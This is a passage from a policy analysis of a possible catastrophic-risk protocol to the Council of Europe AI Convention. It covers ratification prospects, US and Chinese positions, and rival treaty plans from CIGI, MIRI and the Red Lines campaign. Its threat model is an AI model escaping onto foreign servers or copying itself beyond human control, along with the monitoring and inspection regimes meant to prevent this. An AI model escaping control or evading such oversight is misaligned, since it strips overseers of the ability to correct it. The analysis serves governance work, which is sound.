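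Some duties in the protocol need more verification than others. A government that fails to warn its neighbours about an escaped model has a fair chance of being caught, because the neighbours may find the model on their own computers. Nobody abroad would notice if a government let a company skip the assessment before training. The protocol should therefore require every Party to accept contact points and an independent expert evaluation of its regulator every two years, with a published report that leaves out trade secrets.

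Inspection of the developers themselves could start as optional, with each Party accepting it by declaration. States have accepted more openness about CPT visits in this way. In 2025 San Marino became the eighteenth country to agree in advance to the publication of every visit report, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in early 2026. But frontier models are more sensitive than prisons, and the countries with the leading developers might never make the declaration. The other Parties would then have to judge those developers from the evaluations of those countries' regulators.

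## Which states would be bound

As of 23 October 2026, the Convention did not yet bind anyone. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified the Convention. A state would normally have to join the Convention before joining a protocol, so a protocol could realistically bind only the countries likely to ratify the Convention.

### Who has signed

| Date signed | Council of Europe members | Others |
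|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union (ratified 15 May 2026), Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
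| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total when Albania signed. Signing has slowed. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU after the first year, and only four more countries have signed since, none of which hosts a leading AI developer.

No EU member state has signed the Convention in its own name. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Convention have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

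### When the Convention could start

The Convention enters into force once five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have consented to be bound (Article 30(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Wahl describes this as five states, but the article says "signatories", so the EU can be one of the five, though not one of the three because it is not a Council of Europe member. The Convention therefore needs four ratifications in addition to the EU's, including three from members.

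The EU's decision to join without its member states makes those three harder to find. If its member states continue to leave the treaty to the EU, all three must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside it.

If the fifth ratification arrives on 15 March 2027 and at least three of the five are from Council of Europe members, the three-month period in Article 30(3) would end on 15 June. The Convention would enter into force on the first day of the following month, 1 July 2027. The Conference of the Parties would then have twelve months, until 1 July 2028, to adopt its rules of procedure. The first reports would be due within two years of a state becoming a Party, so by 1 July 2029. The EU would have the same deadline, although it would have ratified more than three years before that date.

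For a state that ratifies later, the dates depend on when it ratifies. If Switzerland ratified on 10 October 2028, it would become a Party on 1 February 2029 and have to submit its first report by 1 February 2031.

March 2027 is an assumption and may be optimistic. The Cybercrime Convention had the same threshold of five ratifications, including three from members. Four states had ratified it by December 2003, about two years after it opened for signature, and Lithuania became the fifth in March 2004. The AI Convention had one ratification two years after opening. Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, which together with Albania brought the Cybercrime Convention into force, are now in the EU, so they would probably not ratify the AI Convention separately.

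### Who might ratify next

The British government has given no date for ratifying the Convention. In a House of Lords debate on 23 June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK intended to ratify. The minister did not answer that part of his question, but said that the Convention was flexible, created no new human-rights obligations and allowed regulation sector by sector.

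If she is right, the law isn't holding the UK back. The government has to lay the treaty before Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* points out, and can normally ratify it after 21 sitting days unless either House objects. A protocol would be much harder to implement. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of dangerous ones. Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* reprints the committee's summary, which adds that developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The UK could therefore ratify the Convention without much new law, but it would need an Act of Parliament before it could order a company to suspend a training run.

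Switzerland has the clearest plan to ratify the convention. In February 2025 its government announced that it would do so and asked officials to prepare a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then approve the law, and opponents could demand a referendum, so ratification before 2028 seems unlikely.

It is unclear when Norway, Japan and Canada will ratify. Norway consulted in 2025 on a law to adopt the EU's AI Act, which would give it most of the rules it needs. Japan passed an AI law the same year that relies on companies to cooperate and has no penalties for them. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament suspended, so Canada has no general AI law to implement even the Convention.

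These countries all signed the Cybercrime Convention on the day it opened for signature in November 2001. The time they took to ratify it is a rough guide to how long they might take to ratify the protocol.

| Country | Ratified the Cybercrime Convention | Time since signing | AI Convention ratified after the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2006 | About 4½ years | 2029 |
| United States | 2006 | About 5 years | 2029 |
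| United Kingdom | 2011 | About 9½ years | 2034 |
| Switzerland | 2011 | About 10 years | 2035 |
| Japan | 2012 | About 10½ years | 2035 |
| Canada | 2015 | About 13½ years | 2038 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the AI Convention. The Cybercrime Convention made states change their criminal law and their rules on evidence, but the AI Convention leaves them so much discretion that some may need few changes. The comparison fits a catastrophic-risk protocol better, since such a protocol would also require specific laws. If the UK took nine and a half years to ratify a protocol that opened in 2030, it would join at the end of 2039.

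Smaller countries may provide the missing ratifications sooner. North Macedonia plans to carry out an analysis before ratification and then change its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The country's justice minister welcomed the Convention's flexibility. Three such countries, together with the EU and one other signatory, could bring the Convention into force even if none of the six countries in the table ratified it.

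### The EU as a Party

The EU joined the Council of Europe treaty under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws for the single market. The European Parliament approved joining in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

Under the EU's own treaties, an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states. France therefore has to respect the Convention in the areas the EU controls, even though France has not signed it. If it did not, the European Commission could take it to the EU's court. The other Parties would deal with the EU and would not have to work out whether France or the EU was responsible for a particular rule, at least while the subject stayed within the AI Act.

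Under Article 27(2), EU member states that become Parties apply EU rules among themselves on matters the Convention covers. Other Parties do the same to the extent that EU rules bind them. This would apply to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein if they adopted the AI Act through the European Economic Area, their single-market agreement with the EU. Applying EU rules in this way must not undermine the Convention's purpose or its full application to other Parties.

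Giving EU rules precedence between the states they bind works well for ordinary regulation, because a company in Oslo does not have to follow one set of rules at home and another in Paris, but it could delay warnings in an emergency. Suppose a model escapes from a company in Paris to a server in Oslo. The protocol requires an immediate telephone call, while the AI Act only requires the company to report a serious incident without undue delay. If the drafters copied Article 27(2) unchanged, a government could argue that the Act's looser deadline applied between France and Norway, even though the protocol's would still apply between France and Japan. The protocol should say that EU rules take precedence only when they are at least as strict.

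Article 27(1) also lets Parties keep using existing agreements on the same subject, as long as this is consistent with the Convention's purpose. Two governments whose AI safety institutes already test models together could therefore continue under their own arrangement.

### Countries that need an invitation

A country needs an invitation under Article 31 to join the Convention if it is neither a Council of Europe member nor one of the eleven non-members that helped negotiate it. Once the Convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers can issue an invitation if every Party consents. The decision requires the Committee's usual two-thirds majority, including the vote of every Party with a seat on it.

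Each Party can veto accession by China or India, and also by countries that would probably be uncontroversial, such as South Korea. If North Macedonia were one of the first five Parties, it could keep China out by itself.

Russia is in the same position as China. It left the Council of Europe in March 2022, a month before the committee that negotiated the Convention first met, so it cannot sign as a member or as a negotiating state. If Ukraine became a Party, Russia could join only with Ukraine's consent. A state expelled from the Council of Europe after ratifying the Convention would remain a Party, but Article 23(8) would let the Conference restrict its participation in meetings.

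China would also have difficulty accepting the Convention. Its preamble refers to cooperation with "other States that share the same values", and Article 5 requires measures to protect the separation of powers and judicial independence from misuse of AI. In January 2017, China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist both ideas as mistaken Western thinking. China might accept a duty to warn its neighbours about an escaped model, but under the usual rules it could join the protocol only after ratifying a treaty based on principles it rejects.

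China would probably see little reason to join a European treaty that it had no part in writing, though it is open to international cooperation on AI. It joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

### Where the leading developers are

| Home | Leading developers | Position on the Convention |
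|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Signed, not ratified |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Cannot sign without an invitation |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company | Signed, not ratified |
| France | Mistral AI | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Canada | Cohere | Signed, not ratified |

If the Convention's first five Parties were the EU, Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland and North Macedonia, Mistral would be the only developer in this table headquartered in a Party's territory.

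British ratification would help more than the table suggests. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so British authorities could inspect that work and question the people doing it. But they could not stop the parent company from training a model in the United States. A strict British rule might also give the company a reason to move its riskiest work out of London.

### The American position

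The United States signed the Convention under President Biden, and the signature still stands. As a signatory, it should not deliberately defeat the treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties. A US government could free itself from even this limit by announcing that it did not intend to ratify, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

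Doughty Street Chambers suggests that the United States may never ratify because of its constitutional procedure for treaties, which requires the support of two thirds of the senators voting. This requirement is a serious obstacle, but presidents have joined other international agreements without meeting it. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote because it considered existing American law sufficient to carry it out. A president could try the same with the AI Convention's general duties. It would be much harder with a protocol that required new powers over private companies, because Congress would at least have to pass a law creating those powers.

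Article 33 also lets federal countries limit their obligations by reserving the right to take on duties consistent with how they divide power between central and regional governments. The central government remains bound. But where a matter belongs to the states or provinces and the constitution does not require them to legislate, the central government need only inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. Article 34 allows no other reservation.

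The federal clause should not excuse the United States from much on frontier AI, because a company that trains a model in one state and sells it in all fifty is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. A reluctant administration could still cite California and claim that safety rules are a matter for the states. The protocol should therefore exempt its duties on developers from the federal clause, or require the central government to fill any gaps its states leave.

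The more immediate obstacle to US participation is political. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The protocol would leave decisions about American companies to an American regulator, but that seems unlikely to reassure the Trump administration.

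In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

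The accord overlaps with the protocol's duties on independent evaluation, and a company that already pays an auditor has less reason to object to a rule requiring one. But the accord could also make ratification less likely, because an administration could present it to the Council of Europe as one of the voluntary measures that the Convention allows for private developers. This is another reason for the protocol to rule out such promises.

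A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This agreement is the best evidence that the two governments with the most important developers want to hear from each other when something goes wrong. The channel would serve much the same purpose as the protocol's contact points, and neither government had to accept a human-rights treaty, foreign evaluators or a power to halt training to get it. If the channel works, they may see less need for the protocol. If one of them fails to warn the other about a serious incident, they may become more interested in a binding deadline.

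The current American position could also change. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A protocol that opened for signature in mid-2030, as estimated earlier, would go to his successor, who might have different views or have to respond to an accident that has not happened yet.

### How far a Strasbourg treaty can spread

The Cybercrime Convention is the strongest evidence that countries outside Europe will join a Council of Europe treaty. More than thirty of its roughly 80 parties are not members of the Council, including Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Ghana, Nigeria, the Philippines and Tonga. Many of these non-members took no part in negotiating the convention and joined by invitation, as China or India would have to do to join the AI Convention.

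Countries such as the Philippines had a practical reason to join the Cybercrime Convention. Police in Manila who are investigating a fraud may need records from a company in California, and the convention gives them a better way to request them. The Council of Europe also runs an office in Bucharest that helps countries train investigators and write the necessary laws. A country with no frontier developer could similarly benefit from an AI protocol, for example by getting a warning when a model reaches its servers and help finding the copies. Joining would also be easy for such a country because it would have few companies to restrict.

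Russia, China and India have not joined the Cybercrime Convention after more than two decades. Russia objected to a provision that allows investigators to obtain some data stored in another country without that country's permission. Indian officials have complained that India had no part in drafting the treaty, and have worried about sharing data with foreign police. These objections would also apply to a protocol that let foreign experts evaluate a national regulator or test a developer's model.

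A cybercrime treaty is useful even if some countries don't join, because it helps police in Paris obtain evidence from Ohio whether or not Russia cooperates. An AI protocol would be too, since every developer that follows it is one fewer source of danger. But if the missing countries have nearly all of the leading developers, a large membership elsewhere does little to prevent an AI system from escaping. If eighty states joined but neither the United States nor China did, the Parties would have a very good warning network but little authority over the companies most likely to cause the emergency.

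### Reaching developers through their customers

A Party could make following the protocol a condition of selling models in its market, even for companies whose home countries had not joined. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, because it applies to a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

If the rule covered only the model on sale, it would not cover a model that escaped from internal use in California before release. A stronger rule would apply to all of the developer's conduct. To sell any covered model in Japan, for example, a developer would have to show that it had assessed all of its covered models before training and internal use, including those it never intended to sell. It could show this with reports from an evaluator that the Parties recognised.

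Trade law sometimes allows a country to restrict a foreign product because of how it was produced, if the country treats exporters fairly. In 1996 India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban, but accepted in 2001 that a revised version was justified. The case concerned goods and conservation, so it is less certain that the same reasoning would apply to AI services.

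The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that market rules can also encourage countries to join. It restricted trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals, which made staying out expensive, and eventually every country joined. Customs officers can enforce such a restriction on shipments of refrigerant, but they cannot stop someone in Oslo from downloading a model whose Chinese developer has published its weights for free.

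Companies may also give up the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. The country that loses access may suffer more than the company. In the Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, one peer was already worried about American restrictions on foreigners' access to certain advanced models. A British minister who excluded those models would have to justify the decision to the hospitals and banks that used them.

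Most of the bargaining power would come from the EU, which has about 450 million people. Norway, Switzerland and North Macedonia would add fewer than 20 million between them. The EU could impose the stronger rule without a protocol by amending the AI Act, but it would then face American retaliation alone. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. If the UK, Japan and Canada adopted the same rule on the same day, the market it covered would grow by more than half, to about 680 million people, and the United States would find it harder to single out the EU.

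A market-access condition is therefore worth including, mainly to reach companies that already want to sell in Europe. It would not reach a company that sold nothing in a Party's territory, and regulators would have to rely on documents and evaluators because they could not enter a company's office in San Francisco.

### Making developer states a condition

The drafters could instead delay the protocol's entry into force until certain countries had ratified it. A British government might be more willing to restrict Google DeepMind if it knew that its duties would begin only once the United States was bound to restrict OpenAI in the same way.

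The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, shows the risk of making a treaty's entry into force depend on particular states. It lists 44 countries that must all ratify first. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty is not in force thirty years later. Countries have since built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is.

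A percentage threshold is more flexible than a list of required states. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to ratify, the others could still reach the threshold, but only with Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

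The same approach would not work for AI, because one country has too large a share of the computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. If the protocol required ratification by countries with 55 per cent of that computing power, the United States alone could stop it from entering into force, because all other countries together have only about 25 per cent.

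It would be better to keep the usual five ratifications for entry into force and deal with competition separately. Duties on contact points and incident warnings place little burden on developers, so they could bind every Party from the start. A Party worried about its own companies could be allowed to delay only the duties that might slow them down, such as the safeguards in Annex II, until a named competitor joined. The delay should expire after a few years whether or not the competitor joins. Otherwise, the British government could promise to regulate Google DeepMind once the United States regulated OpenAI, and never have to do so if the United States did not act.

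## When a separate treaty would be the better choice

A protocol to the Convention could not regulate armed forces, and it would probably not bind the United States or China in its first years. Governments could avoid both limits by writing a new treaty, and several groups have published plans for one.

One of the first proposals for a separate treaty was *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025,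 calls on governments to agree on things that AI must never do. More than 300 prominent people have signed it.

### What the new treaties would require

CIGI's plan is the closest in form to a protocol under the Convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty of principles with an early protocol on public safety. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Governments could treat systems of negligible risk however they liked. Developers of systems with a manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, to keep companies and countries from cutting corners as they raced each other. Nobody could build systems in the top tier until adequate safeguards existed.

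Someone has to estimate a system's risk before it can be placed in a tier. When scientists disagree, CIGI would have regulators rely on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. If two assessors disagreed, as in the earlier example, the regulator would use the higher estimate if it was reasonable. The company would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, whereas under HUDERIA it benefits from uncertainty about the risk.

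MIRI's draft avoids the need to estimate risk by banning training above a fixed amount of computing power. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations, and nobody could train a model with more than 10^24, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek V3, which fell below the EU's threshold, used more than three times what MIRI would allow. The draft also restricts research into training powerful models with less computing power, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit useless. MIRI calls its numbers guesses in the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and expects governments to spread the contents over several agreements.

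The Red Lines campaign gives examples of prohibitions but does not endorse any in particular. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as a ban on developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

A ban on self-copying systems fits the case of the model that escaped onto rented servers better than anything in the Convention does. But a developer could break the ban before it was able to test whether its system could copy itself, so the ban would need the same forecasts before training and the same tests afterwards as the protocol.

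### Who would join and who would check

MIRI's proposal would start with the United States and China. They would initially be the only members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. CIGI's proposal would let a core group of countries begin, with the aim that every country eventually joins. The Red Lines campaign does not specify which countries should take part, but suggests that a coalition of willing states could launch the negotiations.

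The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most detailed plan for detecting violations. It relies on counting chips, which are easier to track than software because only a few companies design and make the advanced ones. Governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each reportable training run on site, and any member could request an inspection at short notice.

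As a last resort, the draft would allow members to carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility trying to build superintelligence. The Council of Europe could not put that in a protocol, and its members seem very unlikely to want to.

CIGI proposes an international agency to monitor states and companies, and a separate body to settle disputes, but admits that some of the technology for tracking computing power is not ready. The Red Lines campaign wants an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, alongside national regulators with powers to license and audit developers. Its unexpected supporters include Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, which signed as an organisation, and OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed as an individual. Rotenberg, who helped to prepare the Convention, also signed as an individual, so at least one person close to the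 Convention sees no conflict between it and the campaign.

### Whether governments would accept a new treaty

All three proposals face the criticism that the most important governments do not want them. MIRI's own researchers wrote, when presenting its draft at a conference, that the political will for it does not yet exist (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until an alarming event changes their minds, and it describes a series of smaller steps that the United States and China could take first. One is a secure channel between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, similar to the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026.

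CIGI replies that the scale of the danger gives rivals a strong reason to cooperate, and points out that the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration. The Red Lines campaign cites the Cold War, when the superpowers still agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and a ban on biological weapons.

Comparison with the NPT makes MIRI's proposal look easier to achieve than it is, because the NPT mostly stopped other countries from acquiring weapons that the superpowers already had. MIRI is asking the two leading countries to restrict themselves. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors live beside a missile factory. It shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks on their own most sensitive work, though the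 United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

A less familiar objection is that the case for a treaty is incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, and finds that the book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now. The draft agreement partly answers this objection by showing how a treaty might work, but it does not show that a treaty would be better than, say, an American law that Washington pressed other countries to copy.

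A ban also needs a way to end if scientists learn to build such systems safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified when it would end once it had succeeded. He recommends limiting training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. Without some such arrangement, a country that expects great benefits from AI may refuse to join. A protocol that only required tests and safeguards would largely avoid this problem, since a developer that met the requirements could continue.

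### What governments were discussing in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to persuade governments to agree to it.

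The UN framework is not meant to be a treaty. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions. The organisers also kept military AI off the summit's agenda. Five weeks before the Red Lines campaign's deadline, there was little sign of the agreement the campaign had asked for.

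The more promising news for a new treaty came from smaller groups of countries. According to Gill, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders support a separate Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron wants companies to have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to combine their markets and require pre-release testing and independent audits.

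These calls are not binding, but they suggest a fourth kind of treaty, which willing countries could write themselves. It could contain the same duties as the protocol without requiring anyone to join the Convention first. South Korea, India and Brazil could take part from the first meeting.

The American government is unlikely to join soon. In November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the same article, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary announced the agreement on television, and neither government put it in a written statement.

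### How the options compare

| | Protocol | CIGI | MIRI | Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Excluded | Possible, under a separate protocol | Limits on training cover governments too | Examples include nuclear command and autonomous weapons |
| United States and China | The US has signed the Convention; China needs an invitation | Both wanted, but others could start | Both needed from the start | Both wanted, but others could start |
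| Verification | Experts evaluate regulators; inspecting developers is optional | An agency monitors states and companies | Chip tracking, on-site inspectors, short-notice inspections | An independent body, not yet designed |
| Time to a binding text | Opens in about 2030 at the usual pace | No date; needs a convention as well as a protocol | No date; comes after several smaller steps | Campaign hoped to see talks begin by the end of 2026 |
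| Protection of rights | Builds on a human-rights treaty | Principles that mention privacy and liberty | Protects whistle-blowers; restricts research | Could ban mass surveillance |

MIRI's agreement would be the best of the four at preventing a loss of control if the United States and China adopted it, because it would stop companies from training the models most likely to escape. It also requires the most of its parties and has no effect until both countries agree. The protocol would be easier to bring into force but would cover few of the companies that matter.

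A treaty among the willing countries would have more members than the protocol, and their larger combined market would let them put more pressure on American and Chinese companies. It would still lack authority over what those companies did at home, so it would only partly solve the problem of participation.

### The case for using the Convention

A separate treaty could use the same definition of an AI system that governments agreed on in the Framework Convention, since the Convention's drafters took it from the OECD. A protocol would therefore save less work on definitions than it seems to. In either case, negotiators would still have to define a frontier model and a loss of control, which is the difficult part.

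The Council of Europe also has a secretariat with experience in running negotiations and administering treaties, but a new treaty could use an existing organization's secretariat too. The states that wrote the NPT gave its inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several institutions will share the work of governing AI. If so, no single secretariat would have to be prepared to do all of it.

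A better argument for a protocol is that the framework convention has already been adopted. CIGI's plan requires governments to negotiate a framework convention and then a protocol, and the Council of Europe has finished the first step. In 2024 CIGI noted that the Council of Europe's Convention would be open to all countries and might apply to the development of frontier models, but it considered current international efforts insufficient and proposed a new convention. The obvious reply to the argument for a protocol is that the existing framework covers other subjects, such as privacy and equality. A government that wants only rules on dangerous models gains little from those principles and has to get them through its parliament first.

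The most persuasive argument concerns emergency powers. Any serious treaty on frontier AI will let officials search data centres, read logs and disconnect servers, and some governments will misuse these powers. An official who wants to silence a newspaper could announce that an escaped model is running on its servers. A protocol could borrow from the Cybercrime Convention, which requires its parties to protect human rights and respect proportionality when they use its search and seizure powers. MIRI's draft has no comparable general safeguard, and its restrictions on research would prohibit scientists from sharing some of their work.

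The ECHR binds European governments whichever treaty they are acting under. If British police disconnected a newspaper's servers under a UN treaty, the paper could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The protocol's safeguards would therefore make the most difference in countries outside the ECHR, where they might be the only international safeguards on powers like this. A new treaty could include the same safeguards, but its drafters would have to persuade countries such as China to accept them.

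### The case against using it

Brazil and India may reasonably ask why they should accept rules for the world adopted by 46 European governments, even if the Council of Europe invited both countries to the negotiations. The best reply is that many countries joined the Cybercrime Convention on those terms because it was useful to them. That is a good argument for joining a warning network but a weaker one for accepting limits on development, which a country hoping to build its own frontier models may see as a European attempt to keep it behind.

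The Council of Europe's lack of power over defence is a clearer defect, but moving to another organisation would not automatically fix it. The UN left military AI out of the Bridgetown summit even though no statute required it to. Weapons also have their own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York meeting where ministers and UN officials urged states to open talks on a binding treaty at the convention's review conference that November. A protocol for civilian developers could exist alongside a weapons treaty, but neither would necessarily cover a general-purpose model that escaped from a military laboratory, since such a model may not be a weapon.

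Human-rights lawyers have a different reason to worry about a protocol. Governments bargain when they discuss security, and they might weaken the rest of the Convention in exchange for a strict protocol. For example, a government might agree to have its frontier models tested if the Conference of the Parties recommended a broad reading of the national security exemption. This fear is realistic, because Stoyanova found that states had already lowered the Convention's level of protection while negotiating it.

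The protocol could not weaken the Convention for a state that stayed out, and changing the Convention's text would need every Party's consent. The protocol could also state that it does not reduce any duty under the Convention. But CDNET has limited meeting time, and work on loss of control would leave less of it for problems such as biased welfare systems. Governments that want the protocol should therefore pay for a separate drafting committee.

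The last objection is that a protocol would make it look as if someone were responsible for the whole problem. A minister in Paris or Tokyo who was asked about escaped models could answer that the Council of Europe was dealing with them, although it could not deal with Chinese or American ones. Supporters can reply that nobody is responsible for the problem now, and that a protocol would at least designate an authority to contact in each participating country. The record of earlier treaties could help show whether a protocol would make governments complacent about the risks it did not cover.

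### First step or delay

A regional protocol has led to a global treaty before. In June 1998, European and North American governments adopted a protocol on persistent organic pollutants, which are poisons such as DDT that travel long distances and build up in animals. It covered sixteen substances. UN negotiations on a global treaty began the same month and finished in December 2000, and all twelve substances on the first global list were also on the regional one. Negotiators had settled much of the science in the regional talks, which did not slow the global ones. But industry in rich countries had already stopped making many of these chemicals, whereas AI companies are unwilling to give up their best models.

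Cybercrime is a less encouraging example. When several countries proposed a UN treaty at a crime congress in 2010, the United States and European governments resisted, arguing that the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention was enough. The General Assembly voted to start drafting only in December 2019, by 79 votes to 60, and adopted a treaty five years later. The treaty borrowed many of its provisions from the Cybercrime Convention, which had earlier given governments an excuse not to negotiate one. Some of the delay may have been good, since human-rights groups feared that authoritarian governments would use a UN treaty against their critics.

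A partial treaty can also remove the pressure for a complete one. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The fallout that had frightened the public declined, and testing moved underground, where most of the world's nuclear tests eventually took place. The treaty's preamble stated the aim of ending all tests for all time, but governments did not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996. A sentence in a protocol's preamble welcoming a future global treaty would do similarly little to produce one.

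Landmines are covered by both a protocol and a separate treaty. In May 1996, governments tightened the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but did not ban the mines. Canada was dissatisfied, and that October it invited other countries to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 of them did. The weaker protocol did not prevent a stronger treaty, and it binds the United States, China and Russia, which never joined the ban. The ban also shows that willing governments can produce a treaty in fourteen months, far less time than the AI protocol would probably take in Strasbourg.

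In these cases, the first treaty did the most damage when powerful governments could cite it as a reason to do no more. The risk of this happening with AI seems moderate. The United States and China are not waiting for the Council of Europe to act, so a protocol would take little pressure off them. But it could take pressure off the EU, the UK and Japan, the governments most likely to lead a wider coalition.

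If the United States and China became willing to limit training, they should negotiate a treaty directly rather than going through the Council of Europe first. Governments that mainly want rules for military AI also need another forum. If the 32 states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call were ready to negotiate binding duties, a treaty of their own would be better than the protocol, because it could include more countries and would probably be ready sooner. The protocol is the better choice if only a smaller group of mostly European governments is ready.

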